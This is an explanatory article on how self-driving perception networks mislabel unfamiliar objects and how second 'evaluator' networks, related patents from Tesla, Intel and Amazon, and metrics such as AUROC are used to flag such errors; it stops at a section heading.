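# Uncertainty-aware perception for autonomous vehicles: flagging unfamiliar objects with a second network trained by reinforcement learning

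## Why does a perception network not notice that an object is unfamiliar?

A self-driving car's perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, with a type, position and speed for each. Deep neural networks do most of this work. Engineers train them on large collections of images and laser scans in which people have labelled objects using a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist. Roads also contain loose horses, fallen mattresses and people in carnival costumes. When an object fits none of the classes, the network often assigns it one of them anyway, with a high confidence score.

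Researchers in uncertainty-aware perception try to supply a usable estimate of how far to trust each output. Some methods change the perception network itself, while others leave this primary network unchanged and add an evaluator, a second network that flags inputs that look unfamiliar or primary-network outputs that look unreliable. Developers can train an evaluator by reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions receive higher rewards. They have to supply a rule for scoring actions but don't need to know the best action in advance.

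### From the sensors to the planner

A test vehicle typically carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly. Software aligns these readings and passes them to a detector.

The detector searches the data for regions that might hold an object. In Faster R-CNN, a much-studied research detector, one stage proposes candidate regions and a second scores each region against every class. YOLO detectors do both in one pass. Both kinds produce boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and the software discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually set this threshold where the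 detector performs best on familiar test data. A tracker links the remaining boxes over time to estimate speed and heading, a prediction module extends each path a few seconds ahead, and the planner picks a route that avoids the tracked objects. In this arrangement, the planner receives a label, a box, a path and perhaps a confidence for each object, but not the image, and has no independent way to check them.

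A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates these stages. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 40 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 100 metres away. The system labelled her a vehicle and did not register that she was moving. Over the next few seconds, lidar detected her repeatedly while the label switched between car, bicycle and "other". The tracker restarted at each switch, so it never built up enough history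 to show that she was heading into the car's lane. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video.

Radar and lidar both did their job that night. The labels went wrong, and the error spread from there to tracking, prediction and braking.

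### Why the scores always name something

Many classification networks produce their confidence scores with a function called softmax. The last layer of the network computes one raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N))

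Here s_c is the raw score for class c, N is the number of classes, and p_c is the resulting probability for class c. For example, a network with three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, might output raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2% (they sum to 100% before rounding).

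When the same network sees a mattress, which belongs to none of the three classes, the division still forces the probabilities to sum to one. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) points out that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". The network could in principle give each class a probability of one third, which would at least look like doubt, but ordinary training does not encourage this. It pushes the raw scores apart on labelled examples and leaves them unconstrained on all other inputs. In the example above, a lead of three points over the next class was enough for a probability of 94%.

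Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which could help reveal an unfamiliar object. Subtracting 10 from each of the three scores gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. A region that matches "car" strongly can therefore get the same 94% for "car" as a region that matches nothing on the list well but is closest to "car".

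Object detectors have always had to handle image regions that contain nothing of interest, and designers have tried several ways to let them classify a region as "none of these". Faster R-CNN has a background class, which it learns from unlabelled regions such as road, sky and grass. But Dhamija, Günther and colleagues point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) that a training set can sample only a few of the unlimited other things in the world. They also report that even for a familiar object, the background probability tends to exceed that of the correct class, so in tests the software considers each class probability separately instead of picking the highest.

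The RetinaNet detector gives each class a separate yes-or-no score, so all the scores can be low at once. But a score may still be high for an unfamiliar object, because the set of inputs that count as "cow" is unbounded and can include things far from any cow in the training data. YOLO detectors also compute an "objectness" score, which their designers meant as the probability that a region holds one of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score was high for many unknown objects too.

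### The elephant study and the detectors since

That 2020 paper takes its title from its opening illustration. The detectors were trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs that includes cows and horses but no elephants, clocks, scissors or wrenches. The test pictures contained all four. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet returned "cow" with 0.77. Standard tests at the time did not distinguish a false detection on a patch of wall from one on an unfamiliar object. The paper formally defined the second problem as open-set object detection and proposed a first test protocol and a measure for it.

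*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two of its findings, that a background class handles unknown objects better than RetinaNet's or YOLO's approach and that ordinary tests overestimate most detectors. Han and colleagues also ran a similar test. On VOC images alone, Faster R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 80.1. (This measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.) With four times as many images of unknown objects mixed in, the figure for the same known classes fell to 63.9, and the detector gave unknown objects a known name 48,618 times. That count somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes very low-confidence detections that a car's software would discard, but raising the confidence threshold to 0.1 still left 37,012. A detector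 can also be as confident in an error as in a correct answer. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows a Faster R-CNN labeling sheep as cows and horses with 90% to 98% confidence.

The later detector OpenDet, built by Han and colleagues, learns an extra "unknown" class without any unknown examples, and it reduced the errors in the same test to 32,419. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, 2021) describes a detector that learns new classes one after another as people label them, which helps more once people have labelled a mattress than the first time one appears. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) estimates whether a region holds an object separately from which class the object belongs to, and treats a region with high objectness but low class confidence as an unknown object.

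Open-vocabulary detectors were a bigger change. They learn from very large collections of images and text, and the user gives them a list of class names at run time. The model compares each region of the image with each name and picks the closest. Its training data very likely included elephants, but it can still only label an elephant with a name from the list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these detectors on 4,952 everyday photographs. The test removed from each photograph's list every class that appeared in it, so any detection was an error. The detectors made between 20 and 300 such errors per image. Miller and colleagues warn against interpreting these counts on their own, because the test applied no minimum score. The stronger evidence is that confidence scores did a poor job of separating the errors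 from correct detections. With the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the detections that passed were correct.

When Miller and colleagues lengthened the list for image classifiers that work on the same principle, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at rejecting unknown objects. They also tried adding decoys, random entries meant to attract unknown objects. With 100 random decoys, the detector Detic made no open-set errors but kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections. The most accurate of the seven detectors on familiar classes, ViLD, was also the worst at separating its correct detections from its errors.

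### Four failures and two kinds of uncertainty

"The car did not recognise it" can describe four different events, and a method that catches one of them may be useless against another.

An unfamiliar object is of a kind that rarely or never appears in the training data. How the network handles it depends on what it resembles. Montoya and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and the newer detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They found that objects close to a known class (a fox, for a network that knows dogs) are easier to locate than objects that resemble no known class, but more likely to get the wrong name. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) describes the same pattern in open-vocabulary detectors, which tend to mislabel objects close to a known class and ignore those that are far from any.

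Misclassifying a familiar object is a separate problem, as in the Tempe crash. Uber's system had a pedestrian class, but it could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk, according to an NTSB document that NBC Boston quotes. Smaller errors can also matter. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of a cyclist mistaken for a pedestrian, which makes the planner expect much slower movement.

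Sometimes the network does not detect the object at all. If no box passes the threshold, the planner receives nothing about the object, and an evaluator that scores boxes cannot flag it. Montoya and colleagues examined a widely used test of supposedly unknown objects and found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes detected nothing in 59% of the images in one part of it. The images were general photographs, not street scenes, so the figure does not carry over to roads, but the loss is large enough to take seriously. Part of the loss can happen at the proposal stage. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, 2024) replaced the standard proposal stage with one designed to find objects of any kind, and average recall on classes outside the training set rose by 18.9%.

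Noise, rain, dirt on a lens or a faulty sensor can degrade the measurement without changing the scene. Dhamija and colleagues illustrate how snow or rain can cause a network to label a known object a "bottle" with 0.95 confidence.

These events overlap in practice, since unfamiliarity and degradation are causes while a wrong label and a missing box are results. Heavy rain or an unusual costume can make the network mislabel a pedestrian or miss her entirely.

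Researchers also sort the uncertainty behind such failures by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data did not cover inputs like this one, so many different models would fit the data equally well but give different outputs here. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, gives sensor noise and motion blur as examples. It adds that more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, whereas epistemic uncertainty would vanish if the network had the full range of data to learn from.

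An unfamiliar object is the standard case of epistemic uncertainty. The Lamarr Institute gives the example of a pedestrian in a lion costume, whom a good estimator of epistemic uncertainty should at least flag as new. Degraded signals mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty, but a type of degradation absent from the training data, such as smoke for a network trained in clear air, also raises epistemic uncertainty. A network can misclassify a familiar object because the observation is noisy (aleatoric), as with a half-hidden cyclist, or because the training data has a gap (epistemic), as with a cyclist seen from directly above. A detector that attaches uncertainty to its boxes gives no estimate of either kind for an object without a box.

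A single softmax score cannot distinguish a blurred image of a known object from a clear image of an unknown one. Either can produce a 50–50 split between pedestrian and cyclist. A score of 94% may mean that the image is clear and the object is known, or that the network has missed both problems.

### How researchers score a monitor

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,100 detections. The primary network handled 1,000 of them correctly, all of familiar objects, and the other 100 deserve a flag. The evaluator flags 80 of the 100 and 50 of the 1,000. Its miss rate, the share of cases deserving a flag that it did not flag, is 20%. Its false alarm rate, the share of familiar, correctly handled cases that it flagged, is 5%. Changing the threshold for flagging lowers one rate but raises the other. The number of false flags for each detection that deserves one also depends on how rare such detections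 are. On a road where one detection in 10,000 deserves a flag, a 5% false alarm rate makes that number about 500.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that should be flagged gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen case that should not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1, and many papers multiply the value by 100.

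FPR95 is the share of negative cases that the monitor gets wrong when its threshold is set so that it gets 95% of positive cases right. Lower is better. Papers differ on which cases are positive, so the same number can mean different things. If familiar objects are the positives, an FPR95 of 30% means that the monitor misses 30% of unfamiliar objects and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar objects are the positives, it means that the monitor raises false alarms on 30% of familiar objects and misses 5% of unfamiliar ones. In their 2024 test of open-vocabulary detectors, Miller and colleagues used a related measure, precision at 95% recall, and counted correct detections of known classes as the positives. AUROC is the same whichever cases a paper treats as positive.

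A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about one in 100 of the outputs it gives 99% confidence is wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, found that trained detectors' uncertainty estimates are typically unreliable. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant before softmax. With a constant of 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 94%, 5% and 2% to about 74%, 16% and 10%. But developers choose the constant using familiar data, and the same constant is applied to the scores for the car and the mattress. Henne and colleagues note that this kind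 of calibration fails on inputs too dissimilar to the training data, which are the inputs an evaluator is meant to catch.

In object detection, AUROC and FPR95 also usually cover only the boxes that a detector has produced, so an object it ignores doesn't affect the score. Montoya and colleagues observe that in the test where 59% of one group of images had no detection, earlier papers' scores for that group were based on the remaining 40% or so. One version of "wilderness impact", the measure from the elephant study, is even more misleading, because *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that a detector gets the best possible value by treating every unknown object as background. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) complain in *Open-set object detection* that datasets and even the definition of "unknown" also vary between papers. To account for ignored objects, Montoya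 and colleagues propose labelling the unknown objects in the test images and also measuring the share that the detector finds and marks as unknown, and the share to which it gives a known name.

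## Who has proposed a second network, and what do the proposals describe?

TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), a Taiwanese article whose title means "Amazon's new self-driving patent", reported on 22 July that Amazon had recently applied for a patent for a self-driving system that signals when an object is new to it. The article compares the problem the patent addresses to chatbots that give a wrong answer and apologise only after the user objects. Amazon owns the robotaxi company Zoox, and a late correction would be of little use in a robotaxi. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not take over.

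Searches of the web, news and patent databases did not find the filing itself, and TechNews' summary gives no application number, inventors or claims. Without the claims, it is unclear what the primary network outputs, what an evaluator receives, how Amazon would train it or what a flag would trigger. The design may not have a separate evaluator, and nothing confirms that it uses reinforcement learning.

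If TechNews picked up a fresh publication, Amazon probably filed the application around January 2025, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after the first filing. In IPQwery's *Amazon.com, Inc*, a database listing, most of the Amazon applications published on 2 April 2026 have filing dates in late September 2024, which fits that interval. A headline is not enough to find the application, probably because the listing holds 23,324 patent records for Amazon and its subsidiaries. The applicant may also be Zoox. An examiner's letter on Prosecution Insights, a site that republishes patent office correspondence, shows that Zoox and its parent, Amazon Technologies, file separately.

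Like this one, an older Amazon patent application applies reinforcement learning to unfamiliar surroundings. According to The Daily Upside's *Amazon boosts self driving machines with new patent*, it concerns autonomous agents that learn in simulation and then perform poorly where the real world differs. It uses reinforcement learning to train the agent that acts, not an evaluator.

### Tesla's trigger network

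Tesla's design is far better documented. Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train* lists US patent 12,792,972 B2 as granted and describes a secondary "trigger" network for situations that the car's main network cannot confidently classify. The wording matches application 17/250,825, which Tesla filed in March 2021. Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* reproduces an examiner's letter reviewing that application's claims, as Tesla amended them in December 2025. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what a patent owner could stop others from doing. The examiner rejected that version, so the granted claims may differ in detail.

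The main claim describes a sequence of steps in the car:

1. A processor runs the primary network on the sensor data. One of the network's middle layers produces an "intermediate result", a set of numbers that encodes what the network has extracted so far.
2. The processor checks whether these numbers meet a trigger condition, which indicates that the primary network cannot make a certain classification.
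3. If they do, the processor runs a second network, the trigger classifier, on the same numbers. This produces a score for some object, scenario or feature.
4. The processor compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to transmit some of the sensor data, which Tesla can then use to retrain the primary network or another one.

In one version, the intermediate result comes from the second-to-last layer, just before the network computes its class scores. This layer is a sensible choice because it still holds information that softmax discards. Reading the result takes little extra computation because the primary network has already produced it.

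The examiner's letter includes an example of how to train the trigger classifier. If a driving system has trouble with tunnel exits, engineers collect pictures with and without tunnel exits, run them through the existing network, and train the classifier on the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The classifier can be a support vector machine, a fairly simple method that finds a boundary between two groups of examples. Tesla can then send the trained classifier wirelessly to cars. Other claims limit when it runs, for instance only on certain types of road, when an autonomous driving feature disengages, or after a minimum time has passed since it last saved data.

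The classifier learns from labelled examples, as ordinary supervised evaluators do, to find more of something the engineers already know they need. It is therefore a rather poor detector of the unexpected. A mattress in the road might well meet the trigger condition in step 2, which is the closest the design comes to flagging unfamiliar objects. But a classifier for tunnel exits should then give the mattress a low score, and the car would send nothing. Tesla's list of possible targets also includes "an obstacle in a road", and a classifier for obstacles might detect the mattress if it had learned from similar enough examples.

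The flag also does not immediately help the car that raises it. Under the amended claim, the primary network's final output is "not based on outputs generated by trigger classifiers". If the network has labelled the mattress a car, the planner still receives that label. Any benefit comes only after Tesla has labelled the data, retrained the network and distributed the new version.

In the examiner's view, Tesla was not the first to describe a flag for unrecognised patterns, and the examiner's letter rejects the claims as obvious in light of two earlier patents. One, by Commons, describes a stack of neural networks with added pattern recognisers that respond when a pattern is present but the network does not recognise it. Commons reasons that a familiar pattern produces a strongly correlated response inside the network, while an unfamiliar one makes many neurons respond weakly, with none reaching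 its threshold. The examiner cited the other, by Martinson and colleagues, for comparing a score with a threshold. The two may not add up to Tesla's design, and Tesla did eventually receive a patent, but the basic idea is clearly older than recent headlines suggest.

### Intel's uncertainty metric

Intel's patent application *Devices And Methods for Accurately Identifying Objects In A Vehicle's Environment* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2020) describes a device that collects "contextual variables", such as the car's location, the date and the time, and calculates how likely an object is in that context. Intel filed the application, number 16/830,341, on 26 March 2020, and the patent office published it that July.

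The first group of claims covers the metric. A probabilistic model stores the joint distribution of objects and contexts, meaning the probability of each combination. The probability of an object in a given context then follows from the standard formula:

P(object | context) = P(object, context) / P(context)

Suppose a fleet recorded 10,000 scenes, of which 1,000 were on motorways at night, and two of those included a pedestrian. P(object, context) is 0.0002 and P(context) is 0.1, so the probability of a pedestrian on a motorway at night is 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002. A "pedestrian" label there would look doubtful. The claims base the uncertainty metric on this probability but don't specify how to convert one into the other.

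In a second group of claims, the device then derives a threshold from a previously trained model, compares the metric with it, and uses the result to choose an annotation method. It collects and annotates data about the object, then retrains the model. The model can be stored outside the vehicle, which receives the retrained version. None of the 20 claims describes the car slowing down, stopping or changing its route when the metric is high.

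Intel's metric can miss unfamiliar objects because its calculation depends on the object's label, which normally comes from the primary network. If that network labels a mattress on a motorway "car", the context makes the label look plausible. The metric also casts doubt on correct labels in unusual places, such as a person walking along a motorway at night, when distrusting the detector could be dangerous. The crosswalk rule in Uber's system used context more crudely. Intel's metric would at least keep the label and mark it as uncertain.

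The application mentions reinforcement learning in a general description of machine learning, which lists it alongside supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning as methods any of its models may use. Drafters include such lists to keep a patent broad, so this one is not evidence that Intel planned to train the metric with rewards.

| Proposal | What the evaluator sees | What trains it | What a flag affects |
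|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon filing, reported by TechNews | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Tesla trigger network, described by Prosecution Insights | Numbers from a middle layer of the primary network | Earlier intermediate results for a chosen target, such as tunnel exits | Data collection only |
| Intel metric, by Ahuja and colleagues | A detected object and its context, such as place, date and time | Not fixed by the claims, which require a joint distribution of objects and contexts | Data annotation and retraining; the claims include no driving response |

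### Designs that do affect driving

Other companies' documents connect uncertainty to the car's behaviour, though mostly without a separate evaluator. Patsnap's *Vehicle control based on perception uncertainty* describes a patent application in which the car keeps separate estimates of uncertainty about its sensors, an object's type and the object's future motion. The software uses one or more of these to choose an "uncertainty driving strategy", which the car then follows. Tesla's and Intel's claims lack this link to driving. But an estimate of uncertainty about object type helps only if it rises when the object is unfamiliar, and uncertainty derived from softmax scores often doesn't.

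Zoox has its own patent documents in this area. Fonseca, Kobilarov and colleagues (2022), in *Object Uncertainty Models*, turn predictions about where objects will be into an uncertainty model that the vehicle can use to detect possible collisions. This model covers the movements of objects the system has already detected. Modalavalasa, Bagschik and colleagues (2023), in *Perception error models*, model the perception system's mistakes by comparing vehicle data with ground truth, the record of what was really there. The patent office classified this patent mainly under design verification and simulation, which suggests it is meant more for testing than for monitoring perception in traffic. Both may be related to the filing that TechNews reported, but neither matches its description.

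A second network can also refine the labels of the first, as one does at Motional, another developer of self-driving cars. Motional's *Technically speaking second stage vision adds needed context unique scenarios* gives the example of a vehicle approaching fast from behind. The sensors can track it and tell a car from a truck, and the second network adds whether it is an emergency vehicle. The result goes on to prediction and planning, so it influences driving. But the second network still chooses among categories that engineers defined beforehand, and a network of this kind can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar object such as a mattress, just as the first can.

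Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has applied for a patent on merging two detectors. Gardner and Huang (2026) convert one detection model's output into a form comparable with the probability distribution from another, then combine the two into a single "resolved" output. Disagreement between the detectors could in principle reveal an unfamiliar object, but the method is meant to produce one answer. If both models learned from similar data, they may also make the same mistake without disagreeing.

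Some of this literature mentions reinforcement learning, usually for purposes other than training a second network. Justia's *Zoox, Inc*, a list of the company's patents, includes one on automating reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles. Halder (2019), in *Techniques for Considering Uncertainty in Use of Artificial Intelligence Models*, lists it among the techniques for a system that manages a vehicle's autonomous functions. Neither Tesla's main claim nor any of Intel's describes an evaluator that learns from rewards.

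### What a patent can show

A patent document is good evidence that someone described a design by a certain date, but poor evidence that the design works. A US applicant has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled engineer to make and use it, but does not normally have to build it or submit test results. The examiner mainly checks whether the idea is new, whether it would have been obvious, and whether the claims are clear and cover something patentable. In the seventh round of examination, Tesla and the examiner disagreed about two earlier patents and whether the word "final" made sense in "final output". They were not disputing how many objects the trigger network would miss, and a granted patent would not establish that either.

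The wording of claims also reflects legal strategy. An article on the legal site Mondaq advises lawyers to draft patents on self-driving AI "from the vehicle outward", tying the model to sensors, control circuits or a physical response. A claim that only collects data, analyses it and reports a result risks rejection as an abstract idea. The article cites an application by the carmaker Rivian for predicting faults in a fleet, which was abandoned after such a rejection. If Amazon's claims turn out to include braking after a flag, that would show that Amazon wanted to protect a system that brakes, but it might also reflect its lawyers' knowledge of what examiners accept. Tesla, too, may use uncertainty for driving in ways that this patent does not cover.

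When Amazon won a patent for a delivery robot that could travel by air, land and water, a company spokesperson said that patents do not necessarily reflect current developments in products and services, according to *Prospective Amazon delivery robot would navigate air, land and sea*. The comment predates the 2026 report and concerned a different invention, but it applies just as well here.

Neither Amazon nor Zoox appears to have said publicly that the robotaxi uses the reported design. In August 2026 Zoox's vice president Qi Hommes told Axios that the company had relied on analysis, simulation and data to establish safety, because a vehicle without human controls could not build up supervised test miles as Waymo's cars had. That account does not identify the monitors that run inside the robotaxi. For a recall in July 2026, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published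 by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a software update that improves the vehicle's existing ability to detect heavy smoke. Engineers could make that improvement with or without a second network, so the report does not show whether the robotaxi has one.

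## How can a second network tell that the first is wrong?

The correct label isn't available at run time, so an evaluator has to infer the primary network's errors from indirect signs. Tesla's trigger network gets these signs from one of the primary network's middle layers, and Intel's metric compares a label with its context. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman review studies up to 2023 in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* and list four possible inputs: raw sensor data, the primary network's intermediate results, its final output, or a combination of these. They also sort evaluators by whether the method uses confidence, estimated performance, inconsistencies or past experience.

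### What each input can reveal

An evaluator that receives only the camera image can learn which scenes tend to cause errors. The review describes one that was trained on objects a detector had missed and predicts further misses. It doesn't need a box from the primary network, so it can flag a pedestrian the detector missed. But it has no information about how the primary network processed the image, so it can't catch an internal error on a scene that looks easy.

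Internal features show how the primary network processed the image. One evaluator in the review takes features from the detector's backbone, the layers that turn pixels into visual patterns, and summarises them by their mean, maximum and spread. It then uses these numbers to predict whether the detector's accuracy on that frame is acceptable.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, measured how far the features of each detection lay from those of familiar objects at several depths of a Faster R-CNN. This distance separated familiar from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 93.0 at the end of the backbone, 82.3 in the next block of layers, and between 60 and 77 in the last layers before softmax. Those later layers are trained only to find and separate the known classes, so nothing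 in training makes them keep the information that distinguishes a mattress from a car. Tesla's option of reading the second-to-last layer may therefore work better for tunnel exits than for unfamiliar objects, although a trained classifier can pick up information there that a simple distance misses.

The primary network's final output is the easiest input to obtain, and an evaluator that uses it can work with almost any such network. Confidence scores are unreliable for unfamiliar objects, but the size and shape of a detection add some evidence. If the detector produces no box for an object, the evaluator has no output to assess for it.

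A car can also compare results it already computes. In their review, Yatbaz and colleagues describe checks between a detector and a tracker, between the left and right cameras, and between whole sets of sensors. A crude check over time could have flagged the switching labels in the Tempe crash, but it would miss a wrong label that stays the same from frame to frame. Yatbaz and colleagues also note that such checks fail if all the methods fail.

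Evaluators based on past experience store a record of how the primary network behaved before. One kind records which neurons were active for each training example, as a string of ones and zeros. At run time it counts how many digits differ between the new string and the stored strings for the assigned class, and rejects the label if the count is too high. Another kind stores how well the network performed at each location, which works for a robot on a fixed site but poorly on a road, where new objects such as a fallen mattress can appear at any time.

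### Learning from the primary network's mistakes

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes ConfidNet, an evaluator trained to predict the "true class probability", which is the softmax probability that the primary network gave to the correct class. In the earlier example, the network gave car 94% and pedestrian 5%. The true class probability is 0.94 if the object is a car and 0.05 if it is a pedestrian, although the network's highest score is 0.94 in both cases.

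A true class probability above one half guarantees a correct label, because no other class can have a higher probability. A value below 1/N, where N is the number of classes, guarantees an error, because some other class must have more than 1/N. Between these limits, the label may be right or wrong. With three classes, a true class probability of 0.4 gives a correct label if the other two classes have 0.3 each, but a wrong one if they have 0.5 and 0.1.

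The correct class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet has to learn to estimate this number from examples:

1. Engineers train the primary network as usual and freeze it.
2. They run it on labelled images and record the probability it gives to each correct class.
3. They feed features from its second-to-last layer into ConfidNet, a stack of five fully connected layers that outputs one number between 0 and 1, and train ConfidNet to match the recorded probabilities.
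4. They copy the primary network's earlier layers and adjust the copy for ConfidNet alone. The primary network's own outputs stay the same.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared gap between estimate and target:

L = (1/M) × [(ĉ_1 − c_1)² + … + (ĉ_M − c_M)²]

Here M is the number of examples, c_i is the recorded probability for example i, and ĉ_i is ConfidNet's estimate.

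On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the primary network labels every pixel, ConfidNet raised the AUROC for detecting errors only slightly, from 84.4 to 85.0. One obstacle is that a good primary network makes few mistakes on its training data, so the evaluator has few to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a separate 10% of the images instead, but results got worse on most datasets because such a small set contained no more errors than the training data did. Training on right-or-wrong labels also worked slightly worse than training on the probabilities, which carry more information about each example. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that making ConfidNet deeper did not help.

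A mattress belongs to none of the listed classes, so it has no true class probability, and the training examples include no such objects. ConfidNet might still give it a low score, but nothing in its training ensures that. ConfidNet is properly used to catch familiar objects that the first network has mislabeled.

A more recent evaluator in this line works with models that compare images with written class names. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, give it the model's encoding of the image, the encoding of the predicted name, and a summary of all the candidate names weighted by their relevance to the image. They went back to right-or-wrong labels, with a weighted cross-entropy loss:

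L = −[w_1 · y · log p + w_0 · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

In this formula, y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and p is the evaluator's estimated probability of an error. Engineers can set the weights w_1 and w_0 so that each rare error counts for more than each common success. ViLU needs only the encodings, so a developer could add it to a model without access to the model's internals.

An evaluator can also grade the shape of a result. In semantic segmentation the primary network labels each pixel, and neighbouring pixels with the same label form a segment. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020), in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, used a method called MetaSeg to judge each segment as a whole. It first calculates how uncertain the softmax output is at every pixel. One of its measures is the entropy:

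E = −(1 / log N) × [p_1 log p_1 + … + p_N log p_N]

This is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all N classes have equal shares. MetaSeg averages such measures separately over the segment's interior and boundary, because even a correct segment is usually uncertain at its edges. These averages, together with measures of variation, size and shape, give 75 numbers. A small network uses the numbers to predict the segment's overlap with the real object, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the prediction is below 0.5, MetaSeg flags the segment.

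Oberdiek and colleagues trained both networks on city streets and tested them on a dataset that also included motorways and countryside. The training data had no tractor class, and MetaSeg flagged 77.3% of the tractors. Most of the tractors it missed were largely hidden behind vehicles or standing in a field. The count included only objects at least 128 pixels wide and high, so it doesn't cover distant ones. The method also assumes that an unfamiliar object produces an uncertain or ragged segment, so it would probably miss an elephant that the first network outlined cleanly and labelled "cow" with high confidence.

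### Measuring distance from familiar objects

Some evaluators need no examples of errors. They record where familiar objects lie among the primary network's features and flag anything too far away. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features for the new object, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much familiar objects vary and which features vary together. With a single feature, the formula divides the gap between the object and the class average by the usual spread. A gap of 3 is large if cars typically differ by 1 on that feature and small if they differ by 10. The object's score is its distance to the nearest class.

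The method fails if the primary network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one. Li and Košecká (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection*, call this feature collapse and show an unfamiliar object that their network confidently classified as ground. Their network learns several centres for each class, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the nearest one. To keep the familiar regions of feature space small, they train the network to assign pixels on the boundary between an object and its background low scores for every class. These pixels mix features from both sides, so they are readily available examples of unusual features.

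Lee and colleagues found a different problem in 2026. Small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image lie far from the class averages even when they are familiar. On driving images, a threshold that should have flagged 5% of familiar detections flagged almost none in some groups of boxes and 36.6% in others. Their method, PLUM, therefore compares each box only with familiar boxes of a similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image:

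1. It runs the frozen detector on training images and averages the backbone features inside each box.
2. It calculates the class averages and one shared covariance matrix.
3. It measures a new box's distance to the nearest class average, then corrects for the remaining effect of size.
4. It ranks the result among familiar boxes from the same group and flags the new box if it falls among the most distant 5%.

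This kept the false alarm rate between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group of driving images. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, the correction raised the AUROC from 74.2 to 93.0 with the same detector and features. PLUM doesn't train a second network, and it uses features the detector already computes. A learned evaluator has to improve on these results to justify the extra training and computation.

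### Training on invented objects

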